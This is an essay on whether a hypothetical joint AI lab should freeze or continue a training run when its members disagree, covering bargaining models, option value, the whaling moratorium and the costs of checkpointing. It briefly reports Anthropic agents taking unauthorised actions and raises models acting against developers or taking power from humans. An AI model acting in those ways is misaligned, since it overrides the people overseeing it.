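*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) examined German federalism and the European Community, where governments took part directly in central decisions that in practice needed everyone's agreement. Scharpf called what happens without agreement the "default condition". If governments are discussing a one-off project, the default is that each goes its own way. In a standing joint programme that members can't easily leave, the default is that the existing policy continues. A government that benefits from an old policy can preserve it by refusing to agree to any change, even after circumstances have changed and most of the others want to end it.

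The result, in Scharpf's phrase, was "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". Governments could escape this by looking for the best joint solution rather than bargaining for their own advantage, but that is difficult to write into a treaty. A joint lab that continued by default would be in the same position if the chips, money and staff tied its members together. If the default were a freeze, the roles would be reversed, and members content with the stoppage could preserve it in the same way.

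Members who foresee this become more rigid. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, modelled repeated bargaining between players whose preferences change over time. When each agreement becomes the next default, the players disagree more often than they would with a fixed default. Dziuda and Loeper showed that even players with almost identical preferences may never agree if they care enough about the future.

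Suppose a worrying test result convinces both A and B that the lab should slow down for a month. B would gain 5 units from the slowdown. But the slower pace would then become the default, and B expects A to block a return to full speed for the following four months, during which B would lose 2 units a month. B would lose 8 units to gain 5, so it votes against a slowdown it thinks is right. A would reject a temporary speed-up for the same reason. Both then look more extreme than they are, and an outsider counting votes would conclude that they disagreed about the test result.

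In the invented lab, this problem would arise well before day 60. If "continue" means following the last agreed plan, A has a strong reason never to approve a 120-day plan. It might insist on approving 30 days at a time, or reject any plan without detailed conditions for stopping. B would have a stronger position later, since it could count on finishing a run once the full plan was approved, but it would face a harder negotiation at the start.

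Bowen, Chen and colleagues compared two similar defaults in government budgets, under which spending either lapses unless legislators renew it or continues until they change it. In their model, two parties value public goods differently, and those values can change. When all spending lapses without agreement, the parties choose badly over time. When all of it continues, they have the same problem and can also divide spending badly within a single period. A mixture of the two defaults, or a continuing programme whose terms adjust to circumstances, avoids both problems.

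In some models of this kind, both parties are better off when spending continues by default than when it lapses. This happens when the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences aren't too far apart. Each accepts limits on its own future choices because the same rule protects it when the other is in charge. The founders of an AI lab probably wouldn't meet those conditions, especially if the US remained dominant throughout and the members had very different views of the danger.

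### Where the models fit governments badly

Nash assumed that each bargainer can compare outcomes accurately, knows the other's preferences and bargains equally well. But on day 60, nobody knows what finishing the run is worth, and much of the dispute is about facts. Suppose A believes there is a one-in-ten chance that the finished model will cause a disaster in which A loses 1,000 units. A's expected loss is 100, as much as the entire deal is worth, so no share of the proceeds would persuade A to accept the risk. If B puts the chance at one in a thousand, its expected loss from the same disaster is only 1, so the two disagree about whether there is a gain to divide.

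In that case the default shifts the terms of a deal and also determines whose beliefs the lab acts on. A new test, if the default allows one, could accomplish more than any concession. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, pointed out that groups that defer to the status quo may never learn whether an innovation is any good, and explored trying different policies side by side to find out. A lab could perhaps train a smaller model to investigate the strange result, but it can't both continue and stop the same frontier training run to compare the outcomes.

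The 60/40 splits also require side payments. B could offer A a lower contribution to the lab's costs, more chips on its territory or a larger inspection team. Some of these offers are plausible between governments, but a cautious government that dropped a safety objection in exchange for money would have trouble explaining the deal at home, and an eager one might not be able to promise benefits that its legislature has to fund.

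Nash's example of barter shows what the parties lose when they can't pay each other. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. If the units were dollars and Bill and Jack could use cash, Bill would keep the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack, and pay Jack $5. Each would then gain $9. Without cash, the total gain is a little smaller and, at least if the units are comparable, the division is much less equal. Lab members who can trade only votes, chips and inspections may likewise reach less valuable or less equal deals, or none at all.

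The formula also stops giving a single answer when more than two parties must agree. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein gave an example, due to Shaked, in which three players take turns to propose a division and all three have to accept. If they are reasonably patient, any division can be a stable outcome, because what each player accepts depends on what it expects the others to do next. Reducing nine founders to A and B hides this problem. The simplification is reasonable for seeing which side a default favours, but not for predicting the terms of an actual deal.

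Finally, different parts of a government can want different things. The defence ministry might want the finished model while the interior ministry fears a leak, and the head of government might care mainly about an election in three months. The groups in Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition were all inside a single country. A lab member's cabinet could be in a similar standoff while its delegation waited for instructions, and the other members might mistake the silence for a strategy.

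## The case for a freeze and the objections to it

The four founders who want to stop the invented lab's run on day 60 would gain bargaining power from a freeze, but they could still be right that freezing is the best default. Their case has four premises: some steps a lab can take are irreversible; waiting is reversible; others should not expose a state to a serious risk without its consent; and when well-informed members disagree about whether a step is safe, their disagreement is a sign that it may not be.

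### How much a lab can take back

Releasing the weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. Selling access is partly reversible, since the lab can cut off its customers but can't undo any attacks they have already made with the model's help. Finishing a training run looks easier to reverse than either, since members who regret it can delete the weights.

That assumes the members still control the model when they come to regret it. A thief could copy the weights before then, and a very capable model might act against its developers during training or testing. Scher and colleagues argue for a worldwide halt mainly because of the danger from the AI itself. They think humanity would probably survive AI-enabled wars, cyberattacks and oppression, but might never recover from losing power to AI systems. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around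 10%.

Even so, an irreversible step can be the right one. A 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which decision makers then weigh against the costs in the usual way. Stopping can also have irreversible results, for example if people die of a disease that the finished model would have helped to cure. Supporters of a freeze therefore have to show how much extra weight irreversibility deserves.

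### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry in the same year, worked out part of the answer by studying decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Delaying an irreversible decision has a value of its own if the delay brings new information. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept related to risk aversion.

Suppose that deploying a model gains 100 units if the model is safe and loses 1,500 if it is dangerous. Waiting loses c units but reveals whether the model is safe. If the chance of danger is 10%, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500, or −60 on average. Members who wait will deploy only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 90 − c. If the chance of danger is 1%, deploying now is worth 84 and waiting is worth 99 − c, so waiting is better only if c is less than 15.

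| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 99 − c | 15 |
| 5% | 20 | 95 − c | 75 |
| 10% | −60 | 90 − c | 90 |
| 50% | −700 | 50 − c | 50 |

In the last two rows, the best alternative to waiting is never deploying, which is worth 0. The information gained by waiting is worth most, almost 94 units, when the risk is 6.25%, because deploying and never deploying are then equally attractive. At much higher risks the members would probably reject the model anyway, so they have less reason to wait for more information. Option value therefore supports a pause when a government is unsure about the risk, but a government that is nearly certain of disaster should want a ban.

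The case for a freeze depends on the lab learning something during it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, emphasised that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If a frozen lab learns nothing, then at a 1% risk waiting is worth 84 − c, which is less than deploying immediately by c, the value lost to the delay. At a 10% risk, the members would refuse to deploy both before and after the freeze, so they would lose c and gain nothing.

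Learning a little may not justify waiting either. If the lab's test catches half of all dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, waiting at a 10% risk is worth only 15 − c instead of 90 − c. If the test catches 40% or fewer, it is worthless at that risk, because the members should refuse to deploy even a model that passes.

Real tests could easily be this weak. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. Such tests help identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk.

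The case for a freeze also depends on whether the lab can learn while it is frozen. Fisher and Hanemann gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to extract profitably. If only development produces the information, the case for some development gets stronger. They thought needing to develop in order to learn was unusual when the uncertainty was about environmental damage, which scientists can typically study without developing anything.

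The five founders who want to continue are in effect comparing their lab to the oil company, because they think a finished model will be easier to evaluate. The four objectors think staff can explain the strange result by studying the checkpoint. Neither claim is obviously wrong. But if the five are right, a freeze on day 60 would prevent the learning that is supposed to justify it, and the lab should instead finish the run and freeze before deployment. Option value therefore supports a freeze on releasing models much more firmly than a freeze on training them.

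### The price of waiting

The lab can restart its chips after a freeze with some money and engineering work, but it may not recover its lead over other developers. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

A freeze also can't bring back people who die while it lasts. Bostrom pointed out that 170,000 people die every day and argued that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. On this view, launching superintelligence resembles risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400, then launching immediately raises their life expectancy unless it has more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

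That figure compares launching now with never launching. A freeze is a delay, and Bostrom also derived the best length for one:

Best delay in years = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.69 if the risk halves every year). The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch, or 1/40, and m₁ after a successful one, or 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

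| Risk from launching today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 1.6 years | Wait 1 year |
| 20% | Wait 0.7 years | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

So even an argument that gives great weight to the harm done by delay supports waiting a year or more at a 10% risk, provided that safety improves quickly. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumed that safety research would be most productive in the first weeks or months after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best plan was usually to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

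Bostrom deliberately limited the calculation to the interests of people alive today and left future generations for later work. Anyone who thinks human extinction is bad partly because it would prevent those generations from existing should accept a longer delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

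A freeze at the invented lab would also lead to deaths only if the finished model would have prevented them. Bostrom doubted that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach patients. By freezing, the lab is unlikely to both lose its lead and delay cures for long. If other developers are six months behind, the lab would lose its lead in a long freeze, but cures would arrive only about six months late because those developers would provide them. If nobody else is close, the lab would keep its lead, but many more people may die because of the delay.

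### Who has to consent

If five governments finish the run, they risk the lives of people in the other four countries as well as in their own, unlike a patient who chooses risky surgery and risks only their own life. Many people believe that nobody should impose a serious danger on others without their agreement, even when harm is unlikely.

The five could answer that the other four consented by joining a lab that decides by vote. But the four joined before anyone knew that a half-trained model would be so good at breaking into computers. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation hasn't agreed to whatever the surgeon might want to do after finding something unexpected. Still, governments know that frontier research produces surprises, and they can demand a say in how to handle them before they sign. The consent argument is therefore a better reason to write a freeze into the treaty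 than to override a treaty that provides for something else.

A harder problem is that the danger extends to people outside the member states. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined three parties who could each take a step that affects millions of people. Two of the three favour it, but almost everyone else is against it. They thought a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable, though they left the question open. They also noted that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who gave up that ability because they thought using it was a bad idea. Forethought's states "in good standing" would be in much the same position if they got no vote.

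If every exposed state had to consent, the lab would need the agreement of nearly every government in the world and would probably never deploy anything. Some people would welcome that. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A lab that seeks consent only from its own members has already given up the strict version of the principle.

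No one asks the people who would lose from a freeze, either. Bostrom argued that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch. Supporters of a freeze can reply that imposing a danger is worse than withholding a benefit. Ordinary morality often makes this distinction, but people who judge policies only by their results will reject it.

### When disagreement is a warning

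Bostrom and colleagues illustrated what they called the unilateralist's curse with twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide against it but one goes ahead, the whole world still gets colder. Even if all twenty want what is best for everyone, the outcome depends on the country with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits, and that estimate is probably too optimistic.

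In their model, each party's estimate equals the true value of an action plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each party has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is beneficial. The chance that at least one party makes this mistake is about half with four parties who can act alone, and 79% with nine.

This is a strong argument against letting any single member release the weights or restart a run, but a much weaker one for a freeze, because a veto has the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues showed that when any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome and the group acts too rarely. The following table applies their model to the lab's nine founders, with a true value of −1 for the harmful proposal and +1 for the beneficial one.

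| Who can approve a proposal | Harmful proposal passes | Beneficial proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one founder | 79% | Almost never |
| Any five founders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any six founders | Less than 0.1% | 4% |
| The US and any five others | Less than 0.1% | 18% |
| Only all nine together | Almost never | 79% |

Simple majorities do very well in the table, and on day 60 a simple majority of the founders wants to continue. The table also shows a conflict between two premises of the case for a freeze. The more consent the lab requires, the closer it gets to the rule in the last row, under which good proposals usually fail.

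Supporters can reply that the members can correct a mistaken freeze at the next meeting but not a mistaken release, so it may be worth blocking 4% of good proposals to avoid nearly all the harmful ones. That seems right for releasing weights, but it is less convincing for a training run that the lab could still abandon on day 70.

The model also assumes that the founders make independent errors. But all nine would look at the same test result and many would consult the same experts, so their nine opinions might contain no more information than three or four independent ones.

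What a member should conclude from the disagreement depends on how lopsided it is. A government that is alone in wanting to go ahead, or alone in objecting, should ask why all the others came to the opposite conclusion. But in this model, a five-to-four split is most likely when the true value is very slightly above zero. Taken at face value, such a split is a sign that the question is close, not that there is a hidden disaster. If the question is close, though, a short delay probably gives up little.

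A no vote may not even be evidence of honest doubt. The model assumes that everyone votes for the common good, but a founder may vote no only to get better terms. Bostrom and colleagues made a similar point about UN Security Council vetoes, which governments often defend as good for everyone, though some presumably serve national interests. A lab could ask each objector to specify in advance which test result would change its vote. A government that was only bargaining could still invent a demanding test, but it would find it harder to keep demanding more concessions once the AI model had passed.

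### Attachment to the way things are

Some of the support for a freeze may come from a general preference for leaving things alone. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose between the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 58% of the others preferred the cheaper, less reliable service they already had. Fewer than 6% of each group wanted the other group's arrangement.

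Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this bias. People who think that both increasing and decreasing something would be bad should explain why the present amount is the best one. Someone who opposes a sixty-first day of training could be asked whether the lab should go back to its day-59 checkpoint and, if not, why day 60 is the best place to stop.

The objectors have good answers. Bostrom and Ord accepted that the burden of making a change, or a risk of large losses, can justify staying put. The objectors can say that they don't think day 60 is ideal, but they have seen day 59 and don't know what would happen after day 60. This answer works as long as they plan to find out, but it gets weaker with every month that passes without a test.

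The eager founders may have the same bias, since they are used to a running cluster. A fairer test for both sides is to imagine that a power failure had stopped the run on day 60. Anyone who would vote against restarting it then, but votes against stopping it now, probably just prefers whatever is already happening. The Californian survey also suggests that a default could gain supporters once it is in place. After a year of freeze, some governments that had wanted to continue might see a frozen lab as normal.

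### A temporary freeze that lasted forty years

Some freezes end promptly. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on conditions for resuming the research.

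But Bostrom also warned that an international body with broad discretion over timing might postpone a launch indefinitely. Something like this happened with whaling. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate the hunting of large whales, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Its members were to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider new limits by 1990 at the latest. No provision covered what would happen if they disagreed at the 1990 review. Changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes, so the freeze continued by default and just over a quarter of the votes could preserve it.

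Morishita, who worked at a Japanese fisheries institute and argued for the whaling countries, recounted what happened next in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013). The IWC's scientists spent about eight years developing a very cautious method for calculating safe catches, and finished it in 1992. The commission didn't adopt it at its next meeting, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The commission adopted the method in 1994, but members wanted a monitoring and enforcement system in place before using it, and talks on that system broke down in 2005 after more than 40 meetings. In 2006, a non-binding resolution declaring the moratorium unnecessary passed by one vote. In 2010, a proposed compromise that would have accepted some whaling for ten years in exchange for much smaller catches failed.

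Each side blamed the other for the failed talks on enforcement. But the members had obtained the scientific method they needed to set safe catch limits, and they still kept the limits at zero. Many governments opposed whaling however many whales there were, so better counts would not have changed their votes. A freeze at a joint AI lab could likewise continue after the tests that were supposed to end it, if some members turned out to object to frontier AI itself.

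The moratorium did reduce catches. According to the IWC's *Total catches*, Japan and the Soviet Union took 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1985/86, and the same number a year later, under formal objections to the ban. In 1987/88 the Antarctic catch was 273, all taken by Japan under a scientific research permit. Japan's research catch there had risen to 866 whales by 2005/06.

Norway also objected, which under the whaling convention freed it from the ban. Before the ban, Norway had taken an average of 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the EIA, an environmental campaign group. After several years of hunting only for research, it resumed commercial whaling in 1993 with a catch of 157, which rose to a peak of 763 in 2014. In 2025 it took 428, far below its quota of 1,406, according to Marine Connection, another campaign group, which reports falling demand for the meat. Japan left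 the IWC in 2019 and now hunts commercially as a non-member. The EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, an average of fewer than 1,200 a year. That is less than a quarter of the Antarctic catch in 1985/86 alone.

Some stocks have recovered well. Morishita quoted the IWC's assessment that humpback whales were increasing by about 10% a year in some areas, though blue whales in the Antarctic remained scarce. The EIA credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. Earlier restrictions probably deserve some of the credit, because the last big commercial catches in the Antarctic were all minke whales, which were already abundant.

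The history of whaling counts against the premise that waiting is reversible. Whalers could have gone back to sea at any time, but there were never enough votes to let them. This history also suggests that members who can't end a freeze will look for ways around it, such as objections, research permits and withdrawal.

A freeze at an AI lab could be shorter than the IWC's, because the lab's members would have less reason to accept a stalemate. Morishita argued that most governments lost nothing by opposing whaling, whereas every member of a frozen lab would be paying for idle chips. Whale stocks can also recover on their own while governments argue, but a checkpoint doesn't become safer unless somebody studies it.

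Partial compliance is also worth much less in AI than in whaling. When Norway resumed whaling, it took a few hundred minke whales a year from a large population, and the moratorium still protected most of the others. If one member of a frozen lab kept and published a usable copy of the weights, the freeze on release would fail completely.

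## What it costs to stop and restart a training run

Engineers on large clusters restart training runs constantly, so supporters of a freeze are right that waiting is reversible for the run itself. A freeze is still expensive because the chips, the staff and the models all lose value during the wait.

### What a checkpoint holds

If the invented lab froze its run on day 60, its engineers would first save a checkpoint. To resume properly, they would need both the model weights and the data stored by the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent corrections to the weight and one of the squares of those corrections, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight next. Without these averages, the first steps after a restart would be the wrong size.

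The checkpoint also has to record the run's position in the training data, so that the model doesn't repeat or skip any. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, adds a step counter, the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments, and the state of the random-number generators. With all of this restored, a resumed run can make the same random choices as an uninterrupted one.

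Each weight, or parameter, usually takes up 2 bytes. Adam's two averages and a more precise copy of the weight take 4 bytes each, adding 12 bytes for a total of 14. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise estimates that Adam needs six times as much memory as the weights themselves. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters is therefore about 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

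Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, makes a run harder to pause. The lab has to save finished attempts that the model hasn't learned from yet. To keep an unfinished attempt, such as a programming task the model has worked on for three hours, the lab must save the whole simulated computer, with its files and running programs. Throwing unfinished attempts away is simpler and wastes a few hours of work at most, but it disproportionately discards long tasks. Practice tasks that rely on live websites may also have changed by the time a long freeze ends.

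Labs often don't keep checkpoints for long. The handbook recommends keeping the last three and deleting older ones automatically. In a dispute like the one on day 60, somebody should turn the deletion off, because the objectors would want earlier checkpoints to find out when the model became so good at breaking into computers. Keeping one checkpoint a day for 60 days would require 840 terabytes of storage, a small purchase for a lab with 100,000 chips.

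### How often large runs already stop

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. Suppose a save takes s minutes and failures come M minutes apart on average. Saving every T minutes uses up a fraction s/T of the time. Repeating lost work uses up another T/(2M), because the average failure comes halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when these two losses are equal, which gives:

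T = √(2 × s × M)

This is the Young–Daly rule, which Young published in 1974. *Leto* (October 2026), a paper on recovering from failures, still uses it. The developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived the same formula in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes.

| Time to save | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
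|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 10 seconds | 3 hours | 7.7 minutes | 4.3% |
| 1 minute | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 18 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14% |

Meta's training run for Llama 3, a model it released in 2024, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or roughly one every three hours (*MoFa*, 2025). Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported that Meta's systems had a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Each restart took up to 10 minutes, so the cluster did useful work only 44% of the time.

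They then divided the chips into groups, so one group could restart while the others kept training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the useful share to 80%. With a failure every 18 minutes, the invented lab's run would have had about 4,800 failures by day 60.

Saving a checkpoint also now adds much less time to a run than the one minute given in the table. Wan and colleagues save one in the background after every training step, which slows the run by less than 0.9%. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports completing the whole process in under 10 seconds, though only for models of up to 40 billion parameters.

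Many stops are deliberate. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts on ByteDance's clusters, mostly to improve the code or test new settings. One job on 1,000 chips started 28 times in ten days. After a manual restart, engineers sometimes go back several training steps and check that the model's errors match the earlier ones bit for bit. ByteDance still kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive up to 97% of the time.

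The stop itself costs very little. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a 10-minute restart of 100,000 chips costs about $33,000. If a government used a kill switch without warning and the last checkpoint was 48 minutes old, the lab would lose 80,000 chip-hours of work, worth $160,000.

These restarts follow interruptions of minutes or hours, and restarting after several months would be harder. Technicians would have to find and replace dead parts. If a member had meanwhile taken back some of its chips, engineers would have to divide the checkpoint differently among the remaining chips, and Wan and colleagues found that mistakes in this step can hang a job. Some faults are also slow to find. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. But even if the whole cluster took three days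 to restart, that would add only $14.4 million.

### What idle chips cost

At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. The price could easily be higher. If the hypothetical run cost the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a leading run in 2026, its 288 million chip-hours would cost about $3.80 each, and a 90-day freeze would cost $825 million. At any price per chip-hour, a 90-day freeze costs three quarters as much as the entire 120-day run.

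An hourly price normally includes the chips' depreciation, their electricity and the building, so adding these to the $432 million would count them twice. A lab saves little of that money by switching everything off. If the cluster cost $5 billion and loses its value evenly over five years, it depreciates by about $246 million over 90 days whether or not the chips run, since they lose value largely because newer chips are better. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts with cooling and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 90 days of power cost $26 million, or 6% of the $432 million. A lab that has promised to buy a fixed amount of power might save even less.

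If members shared the loss in proportion to their equity in Forethought's draft, the US would bear $225 million of the $432 million and the average other founder only $8 million. The cost of idle chips would therefore put much more pressure on the US than on any of the four objectors, so a freeze could last longer than one would expect from its total cost.

The lab can recover some of this money by using the chips for something else. If the freeze allows testing, the lab could give 10% of them to the people studying the checkpoint. It could use other chips to run older models for customers, or rent them out. The table counts testing as worth the normal cost of the chips it uses, and omits the small saving on electricity.

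| Use of the chips during a 90-day freeze | Value recovered | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| All off | $0 | $432 million |
| 10% run tests | $43 million | $389 million |
| 10% run tests and 60% serve users at half the normal price | $173 million | $259 million |
| 10% run tests and 60% serve users at the full price | $302 million | $130 million |

The cost in the last row is probably too low. Tens of thousands of chips coming onto the market at once could push prices down, and customers usually want longer contracts than a lab can offer when its freeze might end next week. The lab would also need to prevent customers from using the rented chips to train their own models. Still, what the lab does with its chips during a freeze affects the cost about as much as how long the freeze lasts. The 90-day freeze in the last row costs less than the $144 million for a 30-day freeze with every chip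 off.

Staff are a separate expense. If 500 researchers and engineers cost $1 million each a year, 90 days of their time costs $123 million. Most could do safety or security work during the freeze, so the bigger danger is that they leave. Staff keep changing the code during a long training run, and replacements who didn't know it well would make more mistakes when the run resumed. It is hard to predict how many would leave, but it would presumably depend on whether they believed the freeze would end.

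### Models that age while members argue

A saved run also loses value as training methods improve. On day 60, the checkpoint saves the lab 144 million chip-hours, half of what a new run would need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a 90-day freeze, a new run could match the old one with 220 million chip-hours. Finishing the old run would still take 144 million, so the checkpoint would save only 76 million. After about 230 days, it would save nothing.

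The real break-even point is probably later, because engineers could apply some of the new methods to the second half of the old run, which would make finishing it cheaper too. A frozen lab may also be slow to learn what other developers have discovered. Still, after a freeze of more than a year, a half-finished run would probably be useful for little except research.

A freeze on all training prevents security fixes to models that people are still using. Suppose outsiders find a new way around a model's safeguards every ten days. By the end of a 90-day freeze, there would be nine unfixed flaws, each open for an average of 45 days. After 180 days there would be 18, each open for an average of 90 days, so doubling the length of the freeze would quadruple the total exposure. If the lab could fix each flaw in three days, its exposure over the first 90 days would be one fifteenth as large.

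The lab could block some attacks without retraining the model, by closing accounts or filtering requests. But many filters are AI models that also need training. Withdrawing the model would cut off its users and the income that pays for the idle chips. So the cheapest way to use a frozen cluster may be to serve more people with a model that nobody is allowed to repair, unless the rules exempt small fixes.

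### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning on its unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, and then resumed most of it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company used the time to install live monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which its models practise. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and their teams had to meet set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

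On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a second delay. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons, which were mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment. No safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

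Amodei did not say how much money the delay cost, but he described its effects on Anthropic's schedule and staff. He called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security.

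In return, the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Its shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, but they had been volatile since its stock-market debut that month, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

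If the hypothetical lab left its cluster idle for six weeks, it would lose $202 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic's loss was probably much smaller relative to its size, because it had not yet started the run and could use its chips for other things. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to their later training stages, as it might have done anyway.

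Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. During the wait, the lab can keep testing the new model and its researchers can keep working with the previous one, so a 90-day wait has none of the idle-chip cost of a 90-day freeze.

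The cost is low, but the effect is also fairly small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
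|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

Waiting periods add up across successive models, but the effect is limited because research continues with an only slightly worse model. Lifland thought the 2–3 day figure was slightly too low and stressed that the estimates for the longer wait were very uncertain. Both columns depend on the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

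Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if dangerous superintelligence were six model generations away, a 14-day delay for each would add up to only 84 days. He thought Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors did.

These estimates suggest that if a joint lab froze only its large training runs, the freeze could be cheap but gain very little time. If the four objectors wanted months of real delay, they would have to stop much of the smaller research as well, which would leave more of the chips and staff idle. The invented lab would also find it harder than Anthropic to end the pause, because six governments would have to agree, while Anthropic's management can decide in January that it has made enough progress.

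## The case for letting work continue and the objections to it

In the invented lab, it would take six of the nine governments to end a freeze, so the members who want to finish the run have an obvious reason to prefer the opposite default. Under that default, the chips stay on until day 120 unless at least six founders, including the US, vote to stop. These members argue that everyone already consented to the plan, that a few dissenters shouldn't be able to block the project, that nobody will invest in a lab that any dispute can halt, and that stopping would also harm people.

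### What the members agreed to

The founders approved the 120-day run in advance. They knew roughly what it would cost, and some of them presumably gave up something in return, such as a national model of their own. The four who want to stop on day 60 are asking the others to abandon a bargain that all had accepted as binding. On this view, whoever wants to change the bargain should have to win the votes to do so.

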